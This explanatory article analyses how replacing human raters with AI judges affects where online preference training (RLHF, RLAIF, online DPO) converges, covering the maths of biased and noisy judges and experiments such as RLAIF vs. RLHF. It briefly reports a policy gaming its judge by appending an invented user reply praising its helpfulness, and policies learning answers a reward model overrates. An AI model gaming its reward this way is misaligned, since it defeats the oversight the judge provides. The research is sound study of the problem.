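# Whether AI judges in place of human raters change where online preference training ends up

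## How an online preference loop works and where the judge sits

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT. The model can already write fluent answers but still has to learn which ones people prefer. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes answers like the winner more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the raters are people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the rater is another language model, known as an AI judge. Either method can run as an online loop, in which the model being trained, called the policy, keeps writing new answers to be judged as it changes. Developers now routinely replace human raters with AI judges, but it is not obvious whether this only saves money or also changes how the model behaves at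 the end of training.

Developers have more reason to replace the human rater than any other part of the loop. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts the price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of an AI label at less than a cent. Online training also uses many labels. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps, which took some 256,000 samples. At Lambert's prices, labelling those samples would cost at least a quarter of a million dollars with human raters, or under $2,600 with an AI judge. Human raters would also have to answer in real time while expensive hardware stood idle.

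### One round

In an example from Guo and colleagues, the prompt asks for places to visit in Paris. The policy writes two answers, which differ because a language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution. One recommends Notre-Dame and the other advises skipping Paris for the countryside. The rater picks Notre-Dame. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to favour that answer over the other, and the next prompt goes to the slightly altered policy.

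Because the updated model writes the next round's answers, the labels from one round affect which answers are compared in the next. A rater who slightly prefers longer answers will soon be choosing between answers that are all longer than before, and can again favor the longer ones. How far this goes depends on how the loop uses the rater's choices to update the model.

### From picks to updates

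A pick is a bare yes or no. To learn from it, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

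The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model also simplifies by giving each answer a single score, which leaves no room for circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) and treats many raters as if they had the same taste. Lambert notes that measured human preferences can violate this assumption in both ways.

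The classic way to use the formula is to train a reward model. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit it to preference pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ is the answer that lost. The fitted model can then score any answer, including answers nobody has compared.

Training the policy to chase that score without restraint goes badly, so the standard objective includes a penalty:

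$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before preference training began. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. With a small $\beta$, the policy can move far from the reference to earn more reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and an unpenalised policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The reward, the reference policy and $\beta$ therefore determine where this objective pulls the policy, and replacing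 human raters with an AI judge changes only the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. For the policy that best solves the objective above, the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference. Substituting gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

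$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

An answer's $s$ measures, on a log scale, how much more likely the answer has become under the policy than it was under the reference. Training widens the gap between the winning answer's $s$ and the losing answer's, and the update puts most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Guo and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$. At that setting, the odds of the winner against the loser must grow about 22,000-fold relative to the reference before the policy implies a 73% preference for the winner. The increase is this large because the probabilities belong to whole answers. Spread over a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), it comes to about a tenth more per token.

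The loss depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so training can lower both. Lambert reports that this often happens in practice, with the rejected answer's probability falling faster. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that no human or AI has judged, which would affect where the loop ends up.

None of these formulas requires the judge to be human. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) formalizes online DPO with a "preference oracle" that returns +1 or −1, and anything that can return those two values can serve as the oracle. The judge's identity can therefore affect the outcome only through which answers win, how consistently they win, and which answers the judge sees.

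### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

DPO began as an offline method. Its original recipe samples pairs of answers once, from the reference policy, has people label them, and trains on that fixed dataset. Guo and colleagues call feedback online when it arrives during training and concerns answers that the current policy has just written, and offline when the answers and labels date from before training. On-policy and off-policy describe only the authorship of the answers: they are on-policy if the current policy wrote both, off-policy otherwise. The two distinctions usually travel together, though a developer who mixed old pairs with fresh ones would be training online and partly off-policy. Even a dataset written by the starting model itself is on-policy only for the very first update, because after that the policy has moved. (Lambert notes a looser usage among people who buy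 preference data, for whom "on-policy" means only that the answers come from the same family of models.)

Offline data trains the policy to choose between answers it would be unlikely to write itself. Guo and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large, a small older model, and found that it assigned clearly lower probability to another model's answers than to its own, whether its own had won or lost their comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) warns against using DPO when the dataset covers the possible answers poorly, and suggests running DPO online as one way to address this. Online training needs a judge available at every step, and an AI model can fill that role.

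### Where an AI judge can sit

The oldest arrangement keeps the judge outside the training loop. In the standard RLAIF setup in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the experimenters give an off-the-shelf language model instructions, a prompt and two answers, then record the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token. The order of the answers affects the result, especially with smaller judges, so they run each comparison in both orders and average the results. This produces a soft label, such as 60/40, where a human rater would usually just pick one answer. A reward model then learns from these labels, and the policy trains against the reward model, so the judge never scores the policy's outputs as they change during training.

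Lee and colleagues also tried putting the judge directly into training, with no reward model in between. The judge reads a single answer and rates it from 1 to 10. The researchers average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, which yields a fractional score such as 7.3. They then rescale that score to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

Guo and colleagues kept the pairwise comparison and made it live. Their method, online AI feedback, starts from a set of prompts, a starting model, a judge, a loss function such as DPO's and a number of steps $T$. It then runs as follows:

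1. Begin step $t$, counting up from 0.
2. Draw a prompt from the set.
3. Sample two answers from the current policy.
4. Have the judge pick the preferred one.
5. Take one gradient step on the loss, which produces the policy for step $t+1$.
6. Go back to line 1, and after the last step output the policy.

In their experiments, the policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, the judge was the large version, and each batch had 128 prompts. Human raters preferred the trained policy's answers to those from offline training about two-thirds of the time. The update in line 5 treats the answers and the label as fixed, even though both depend on the policy's parameters, so no gradient flows back through the judge. Anything the policy learns about the judge's preferences comes from which answers won.

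In early runs, the policy began adding an invented reply in which the user thanked it for being so helpful. Guo and colleagues stopped this by adding a line to the judge's instructions saying that such answers should not count as helpful. This kind of repair is easy with a live judge because its criterion is a paragraph of text. With a reward model, they would have had to relabel data and retrain.

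Later versions of the loop vary the details. For example, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, sample several candidate answers per prompt, send a few of the possible pairs to a judge (OpenAI's GPT-5 models, in some runs) and keep the reference policy fixed. Choosing the pairs by an uncertainty measure barely improved the win rate over choosing them at random.

Finally, the judge can be the policy itself, either as a frozen copy or as the model being trained. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was the same checkpoint (saved copy of the model) as the starting policy, and it stayed frozen while the policy trained. In the "self-rewarding" approach of Yuan and colleagues (2024), which Guo and colleagues discuss, the policy labels its own answers as it trains, so the judge changes with the policy. An argument about where the loop ends up has to treat the two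 cases separately, because a frozen judge gives the loop a fixed target and a changing one may not.

### What "human-labelled" usually means

Almost nobody runs this loop with a person at line 4. Guo and colleagues regard live human labelling as prohibitively expensive. Developers usually collect human comparisons first, fit a reward model to them, and train the policy against that model. The reward model often stays unchanged for the whole run. Because it learned from answers that an earlier model wrote, its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's answers move away from those, a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons helps but takes time.

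People still supply new labels, but only at intervals. Lambert describes contracts with data vendors that run for about six weeks and deliver labels in weekly batches, with one of the smaller contracts priced at around $500,000. Lambert also mentions 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Between deliveries, the policy trains against a reward model fitted to preferences that people gave some weeks earlier, on answers from a somewhat different model.

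Moving from ordinary RLHF to online AI feedback changes whose preferences count, and it also replaces a frozen reward model with a judge that reads each new answer. The second change alone can have a large effect. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels, and again with the judge itself labelling answers during training. The preferences came from an AI in both runs, but a separate AI evaluator preferred the reward-model version in fewer than 30% of comparisons. Finding a difference between RLHF and live AI feedback is therefore not enough to conclude that differences between human and AI preferences caused it.

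### Two senses of "converge"

A loop's mathematical end point is the distribution of answers it would approach if training went on indefinitely with the same judge, reference policy and $\beta$. Much about it can be derived mathematically. In everyday use, a loop has converged when developers stop training and keep a checkpoint. Guo and colleagues chose their final DPO models by looking at outputs and at win rate against the starting model on a development set, with Google's Gemini Pro as evaluator. They deliberately chose a different model from the training judge to lower the risk of rewarding tricks that worked only on that judge. Oh and colleagues trained for a fixed budget.

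When training stops can change which method looks better. In Guo and colleagues' summarisation task, offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply at around step 3,500, while online DPO kept improving and overtook it only after about step 4,000. Someone who stopped both runs at step 3,000 would have concluded that offline training was better. The choice of measure also matters. When Oh and colleagues trained against a weak reward model, win rates scored by that model often passed 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. A developer watching only the win rate would have kept those checkpoints.

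Nearly all the experimental evidence on human and AI feedback comes from checkpoints, which are models saved partway through training. Two loops that start from the same model, with the same penalty for moving away from it, will look alike early on even if their end points are far apart. A tie between human and AI feedback after a few thousand steps is therefore only weak evidence that their end points are the same.

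## What the loop converges to in theory

The standard objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy takes the reference policy's probability for every answer, multiplies it by an exponential of the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

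Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. The expression for the reward that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO is this formula rearranged, and it also shows why no other policy does better. Substitute $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$ into the objective, and for any policy $\pi$ it equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the objective reaches its maximum only at $\pi^*$. With a fixed judge, a fixed reference policy and enough training, the loop converges to $\pi^*$. Online DPO converges to the same policy if the judge's picks follow the Bradley-Terry model and training samples enough of the possible answers.

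Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

Only the differences between rewards matter, so the end point is the same if a judge scores every answer half a point higher than people do. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however highly the judge would score it. Language models give nearly every string of words some probability, so in practice the limit is which answers get sampled. As Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, the chance that $N$ samples all miss an answer of probability $p$ is $(1-p)^N$. A loop that samples a million answers to a prompt will almost certainly not show the judge a one-in-a-billion answer.

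### What a biased judge does to the end point

Suppose the AI judge's reward is the human reward plus a bias, $r_J(x,y) = r_H(x,y) + b(x,y)$. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

$$\pi^*_J(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^*_H(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{b(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training with an AI judge converges to the policy that human feedback would produce, but with each answer's probability reweighted by the judge's bias. Developers would get the same policy by training on human feedback to convergence, making the result the new reference policy, and then training on the bias alone.

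Because the bias is divided by $\beta$ in the exponent, small biases can have large effects. At $\beta = 0.1$, a bias of 0.1 toward an answer multiplies its odds by 2.7, and a bias of 0.4 multiplies them by 55. A bias of 2 multiplies them by about 485 million, enough to make a very rare answer common if it is ever sampled. The penalty for leaving the reference policy gives little protection against answers that the judge overrates by that much.

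Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which the starting model writes equally often. If people's rewards are 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, raters would pick A only 55% of the time. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favor of A at the end point are $e^{0.2/0.1} = 7.4$ to 1, so a policy trained on human feedback writes A 88% of the time.

An AI judge with a bias of 0.4 toward B gives A a reward of 1.0 and B a reward of 1.2, so the policy writes B 88% of the time. By people's scores, the average answer falls from 0.98 to 0.82, close to B's score of 0.8. A judge with a bias of only 0.1 still ranks A first, but the gap between the rewards is half what it is with human raters, and A's share drops from 88% to 73%.

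### Moving the anchor

These end points assume that the reference policy never changes. Developers often run DPO in rounds instead, and, as *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes, typically make the policy from one round the reference policy for the next. This re-anchoring changes the end point a great deal. Each round multiplies every answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, so after $t$ rounds

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

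This is the original formula with $\beta$ divided by $t$. Shu and colleagues prove the result assuming each round solves its objective exactly. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ end where a single round at $\beta = 0.01$ would, even though no one round moves the policy far from its reference. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) adds a proof that every such round brings the policy closer, in KL divergence, to the optimal policy for whatever preferences the loop receives, including those of a biased judge.

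For the two answers above, the share of A develops as follows:

| Re-anchored rounds | Human raters | AI judge, bias 0.1 toward B | AI judge, bias 0.4 toward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 2% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% | under 0.1% |

Training with the mildly biased judge trails training with human raters by 15 percentage points after one round and by less than one point after five. With the strongly biased judge, the gap grows each round. If training continues, all the probability goes to whichever answer has the highest reward, and the size of that answer's lead affects only how long this takes.

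A bias moves the anchored end point unless it is the same for every answer to the prompt, but it moves the unanchored limit only if it changes which answers rank top. Even a small bias can do this, because open-ended prompts probably have many answers that people rate about equally. If ten phrasings tie for first place with human raters, the limit keeps all ten in their starting proportions, and the slightest bias toward one of them eventually eliminates the other nine. This can take many rounds. From an even start, one answer needs about $4.6\,\beta/\text{gap}$ rounds to reach odds of 99 to 1 against another. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is five rounds for a gap of 0.1 and 460 rounds for a gap of 0.001.

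Experiments on real models broadly agree with the theory. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested repeated cycles of DPO on a small Qwen model seeded with a persona, such as a misanthropic one. The trait did not grow when every cycle restarted from the initial model, which also served as the reference policy. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared the two kinds of anchor on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. At a penalty strength of 0.1, re-anchoring scored 83.9 and 51.2 on two mathematics tests, against 79.9 and 48.0 with a fixed reference policy. With re-anchoring, the variety of the model's solutions also fell quickly. Weakening the penalty to 0.01 while re-anchoring lowered the scores to 81.7 and 50.1. The exact theory predicts no such drop if the reward measures what the tests measure, so either the reward or the training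 was imperfect.

### Selection alone is enough

The same drift toward top-scoring answers appears in loops that have no explicit penalty and never train on a losing answer. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by image generators such as Midjourney, where users pick one of four pictures and the picks enter the training data of later models. In the paper's setup, a model produces $K$ candidates, a rater picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. When $K$ is very large, one round multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r}$, up to rescaling. After $t$ such rounds, the model matches the end point of RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$.

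Their central lemma gives the speed. Let $r_*$ be the highest reward within the starting model's reach. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The average of $e^r$ never falls, and it rises fastest when outputs differ most in reward. It cannot exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the increases must shrink to zero, and so must the variance in reward. The loop leaves a model unchanged only if all its outputs earn the same reward. If the starting model gives the top-scoring outputs some positive probability, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs.

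The lemma also holds for pairs ($K=2$), but progress is slower. One round can multiply an output's probability by at most $K$, so with pairs it can at most double. An answer that starts with a probability of one in a million needs about twenty rounds to become common, even if it wins every comparison.

Ferbach and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used a classifier as the rater and rewarded pictures that looked like aeroplanes, and within ten rounds the model produced almost nothing else. A second run is closer to the case of a subtly biased judge. They based the reward on the classifier's confidence in whatever class it recognised, without choosing a class to favour. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes in the model's output grew steadily more uneven.

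Adding reference data, either real examples or samples from the starting model, to each round's training set changes the outcome. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ still ends up above its starting value, while the model stays within a bounded KL divergence of the reference distribution. With pairwise picks, the proof requires reference data to make up more than half of each round's training set. In the CIFAR-10 run with two-thirds reference data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward rose before levelling off.

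Reference data therefore acts as an anchor, and small biases matter again, though less. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, derive the resulting end point for large $K$. If $\eta$ is the share of picked outputs in each round's data and $\tau$ the sharpness of the rater's choices, it is

$$p(y) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{Z}{Z - \eta\, e^{\tau r(y)}}$$

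where $Z$ is again the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Applied to answers A and B, with a third of the data coming from picks and $\tau = 10$ (the equivalent of $\beta = 0.1$), the formula gives A a share of 64% with human raters. The mildly biased judge brings it to 60% and the strongly biased one to 36%. However many rounds follow, the loop stays there.

### Noise and bias

An AI judge with exactly the same preferences as people can still lead to a different end point, because raters also differ in how consistent they are. If people prefer one answer 95% of the time, the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model is 2.9. If 25% of the labels are then flipped at random, the preferred answer wins $0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.05 = 72.5\%$ of comparisons, and the gap falls to 1.0. The ranking stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but the end point depends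 on the gap divided by $\beta$, so shrinking the gap has the same effect as raising $\beta$. A judge that makes fewer random errors than people therefore acts like a smaller $\beta$ and moves the policy further in the same direction.

The match with $\beta$ is only approximate because random flips compress large gaps more than small ones. At a flip rate of 25%, a small gap roughly halves, while no gap can exceed 1.1 however lopsided the true preference, so a 95% preference becomes hard to distinguish from a 99% one.

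In the example with A and B, flipping a quarter of the human labels cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.1, and A's share at the end point from 88% to 73%. The mildly biased judge also produced 73%. An experimenter who saw only this pair of answers, at one setting of $\beta$, could not tell a noisy rater from a biased one. Testing more answers would distinguish them, because noise pulls all the probabilities back toward the reference policy while a bias favours particular answers. Re-anchoring would also help, since noise only slows the loop, but a large enough bias changes its end point.

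At the other extreme is a judge that always gives the same verdict on a given pair, as a language model does when it answers without random sampling. If A wins every time, the fitted reward gap has no finite value, and the end-point formula puts all the probability on A for any $\beta$, even if A is only slightly better. Actual training stops well before that point, and soft labels of the kind Lee and colleagues used keep the gap finite, since a 60/40 verdict corresponds to a gap of 0.4. But when human and AI feedback are compared at equal $\beta$, the AI-judged policy may end up further from the starting model only because its judge was more consistent, and this would look like a difference between the judges' preferences.

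Re-anchoring makes the difference between random and consistent errors matter more. *TPMM-DPO* warns that when noisy labels distort one round's policy, the distortion passes into the next round's objective and can build up. If the judge's error in round $k$ is $b_k$, the end-point formula gives a policy after $t$ rounds proportional to $\pi_0 \exp\big((t\,r_H + b_1 + \dots + b_t)/\beta\big)$. Errors that are independent from round to round partly cancel, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt{t}$ while the human part grows like $t$. A consistent bias also grows like $t$, so over many rounds a precise judge with such a bias is more of a worry than a panel of careless raters whose errors are independent.

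### Preferences that no single score fits

Everything so far gives each answer one reward, which cannot represent the circular preferences that a group of raters can have even when each individual is consistent. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), a population contains three types of rater, each with one firm opinion and no preference otherwise. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the types are equally common, each answer beats one alternative and loses to the other, each two-thirds of the time. If the first type is slightly less common than the others, answer 1 gets the highest fitted reward and a policy that maximises reward with no penalty always writes answer 1, whereas if that type is slightly more common, the policy always writes answer 2.

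An AI judge that weighted these three opinions slightly differently from a human panel could flip the unanchored limit in this way. The anchored end point would barely change, because the fitted rewards are nearly equal and the policy would stay near its reference.

Munos and colleagues propose a different target, as do Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Treat training as a game between two policies, each trying to write the answer that raters prefer, and look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

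$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

No other policy beats this one more than half the time. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium, and social choice theorists call it a minimax winner or von Neumann winner. It is usually a mixture of answers, and, as *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, it remains well defined when preferences cycle. In the example with three equal groups, the policy writes each answer a third of the time. If the first group shrinks by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the shares become $1/3 + \varepsilon/2$ for answers 1 and 2 and $1/3 - \varepsilon$ for answer 3. So a small difference between judge and panel produces only a small difference in the policy. Where a single reward fits the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises that reward.

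Swamy and colleagues sample several answers from the current policy, have the judge compare them all, and use each answer's share of wins as its reward. They prove that the average of the policies over training approaches the minimax winner. The latest policy, which is the one developers would normally keep, may continue to circle around it. Munos and colleagues fix this by making the opponent a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy then converges to the unique equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. After $T$ steps, the remaining divergence is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$, where $\tau$ now stands for the strength of the penalty.

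Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment, with Google's PaLM 2 as evaluator, is encouraging but not decisive. Their best version won about 60% of comparisons with an ordinary RLHF policy. A policy trained only to beat the starting model lost to that RLHF policy 85% of the time, so the choice of opponent matters a lot. They caution that the RLHF policy learned from a reward model and theirs from a pairwise preference model, so some of the gap may come from the quality of those models.

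### When the target moves

Munos and colleagues also show that, when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit raters' preferences, a fitted reward depends on which answers the raters compared. A reward model scores an answer relative to the others in its training data. If developers refit it to answers from a changed policy, the rewards can change even though nobody's preferences have. The end-point formula then describes only the loop's current end point, which shifts as training continues.

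*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses that situation. The policy's answers earn reward and also become training data for the next reward model. The policy's full gradient has a term for each effect, but standard training drops the second term. The policy then learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error.

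In a simulation with a known true utility, standard training first approached the best answer and then drifted away from it. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility. Restoring the missing term prevented this drift. In a test on a small Llama model, the corrected method won 63% of untied comparisons with standard training when it used the preference judge to correct its rewards, and 55% when it estimated the correction from successive reward models. The labels in this test came from an AI judge, so the problem comes from retraining reward models rather than from using human raters. A frozen AI judge that labels answers directly also makes errors, but they don't change during training because its parameters aren't updated on the policy's answers.

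Users' preferences may change during training. Wei and colleagues model users whose tastes drift toward whatever the model shows them, while the model trains on what they pick. Without reference data, the system can settle on any single output, with the model producing only that output and users liking it best. It will settle on any output that starts with a large enough lead. In their CIFAR-10 simulation, the model went from about 10% aeroplanes to more than 95% in twenty rounds when users initially preferred aeroplanes, and it ended with cats when they initially preferred cats.

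With 90% reference data in each round, both runs stayed close to an even mix of classes. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data produces a single end point whatever the starting tastes, but at the experiment's settings their guarantee would apply only if users' picks made up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. The simulation suggests that far less reference data is enough, at least for ten classes of picture and simulated users. A frozen AI judge cannot drift, but the simulation cannot show whether paid raters drift in this way over a labelling contract.

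*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train partly on each other's outputs. With enough real data in both training sets, the pair settles at a single stable point. But adding human-picked data to one model's training set can leave that model less aligned with its own users at that point, even if the data improves its alignment at first.

The paper's example couples a captioning model with an image model. Human picks improve the captions by one unit on the users' measure, the images change in response to the new captions, and the captions change in response to the new images. The calculated net effect is a loss of half a unit. But the system is unstable with these numbers. Each full exchange between the models multiplies part of any deviation from the calculated result by about −1.6, so repeated training would never reach it. In a larger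 simulation in the same paper, more human curation of one model also made the other less aligned when the coupling was strong.

A policy and an AI judge would form such a pair if developers retrained each on the other's output, but not if the judge is frozen. The simple end-point formula therefore fits a loop with a frozen AI judge better than it fits RLHF with periodic retraining, where both the raters and the reward model can change.

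## Experiments that compare AI feedback with human feedback

An experimenter could isolate the judge's effect by training the same starting model twice with the same prompts, answers, algorithm and $\beta$, changing only who labels the answers. Lee and colleagues came close to this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old. Their result is still standard evidence that AI feedback can replace human feedback. For example, the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites it for the claim that AI feedback can be competitive in some settings.

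### The same answers with different labels

Lee and colleagues took collections of answer pairs that people had already labelled for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. PaLM 2 Large then labelled the same pairs. The experimenters trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and trained a policy against each. Both policies started from the same small PaLM 2 model and trained with $\beta = 0.05$. New human evaluators then judged the results:

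| Task and measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate over the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpfulness, win rate over the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmlessness, share of answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The AI-trained policy won 50% of comparisons against the human-trained policy on summaries and 52% on helpfulness, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates against that model to 59% and 61%, but the two policies remained about equal. A summariser trained on both AI and human labels did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

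The AI judge agreed with the human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while human raters agree with one another on 73–77%. This comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because the 78% covers only pairs where the human rater was confident, while the 73–77% describes the whole dataset.

Harmlessness is the only task with a clear difference, and the AI-trained policy did better on it. Evaluators rated each answer separately because many pairs were equally safe and so hard to rank. If the people who labelled the training pairs had the same difficulty, many of their choices were close to random. Such noise keeps a policy closer to its starting point, which would fit the human-trained policy's score of 76%, halfway between the starting model's 64% and the AI-trained policy's 88%. But an AI judge that penalized harm more heavily than the human labellers did could produce the same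 scores. The review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. This result is compatible with either noise in the human feedback or bias in the AI feedback.

The two runs were also imperfectly matched. The AI labels were soft (60/40, say) while the human labels were all-or-nothing, so the same $\beta$ may not have constrained the two policies equally. For summaries, the two reward models started from different checkpoints. The experimenters also chose the final version of every policy using an off-the-shelf language model's judgments and their own reading of a dozen examples. Because an AI's judgments helped select both policies, they could have looked more alike than they were.

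### What a tie can hide

A head-to-head win rate of 50% means that evaluators liked the two policies' answers equally often, but the answers themselves can be very different. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the human-trained policy writes A 88% of the time, and the policy trained with the strongly biased judge writes B equally often. Because people only slightly prefer A, they would choose the human-trained policy in 54% of comparisons. An experimenter would need about 1,400 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% significance level. Against a policy trained with the mildly biased judge, the human-trained policy would win 50.7% of the time, which almost no human evaluation could distinguish from a tie.

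Lee and colleagues collected ratings on roughly 2,000 prompts across all their comparisons. Even if a single comparison had used all of them, its margin of error would have been about two percentage points. The ratings are enough to rule out a large loss of quality from using AI labels, but they are much weaker evidence about prompts with many answers that people rate about equally, where a small bias can most easily change where training ends up.

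They also read the summaries themselves and found that the two policies often wrote similar things, but the one trained on human feedback sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age of 20 for a poster who never gave one. The policy trained on AI feedback wrote more run-on sentences and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the poster had not asked that. Blind human ratings of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, though a sample that small could only have revealed a large difference.

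### Label accuracy and the trained policy

The ties are surprising because the reward model trained on human labels predicted human preferences better than the one trained on AI labels. On held-out helpfulness pairs, the first picked the human favourite 76% of the time and the second 68%, yet the policies' win rates over the starting model were one point apart. Random labelling errors may slow training without changing which answers the policy learns to favour. Another possible reason is that the held-out pairs came from existing datasets, and accuracy on those may not carry over to the answers a policy writes after training.

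A much weaker judge also worked. When Lee and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 Large with a judge the same size as the policy, agreement with human labels on summaries fell to 63%. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the smaller judge chose the same position in 56% of pairs. The policy trained with this judge still beat the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge.

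When the small judge scored answers directly during training, without a reward model, the resulting policy beat the starting model 74% of the time and the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time. Removing the reward model raised the win rate over the starting model by six points, whereas switching from human to AI labels had lowered it by two. On helpfulness, the direct judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy, and the trained policy still beat that checkpoint 66% of the time.

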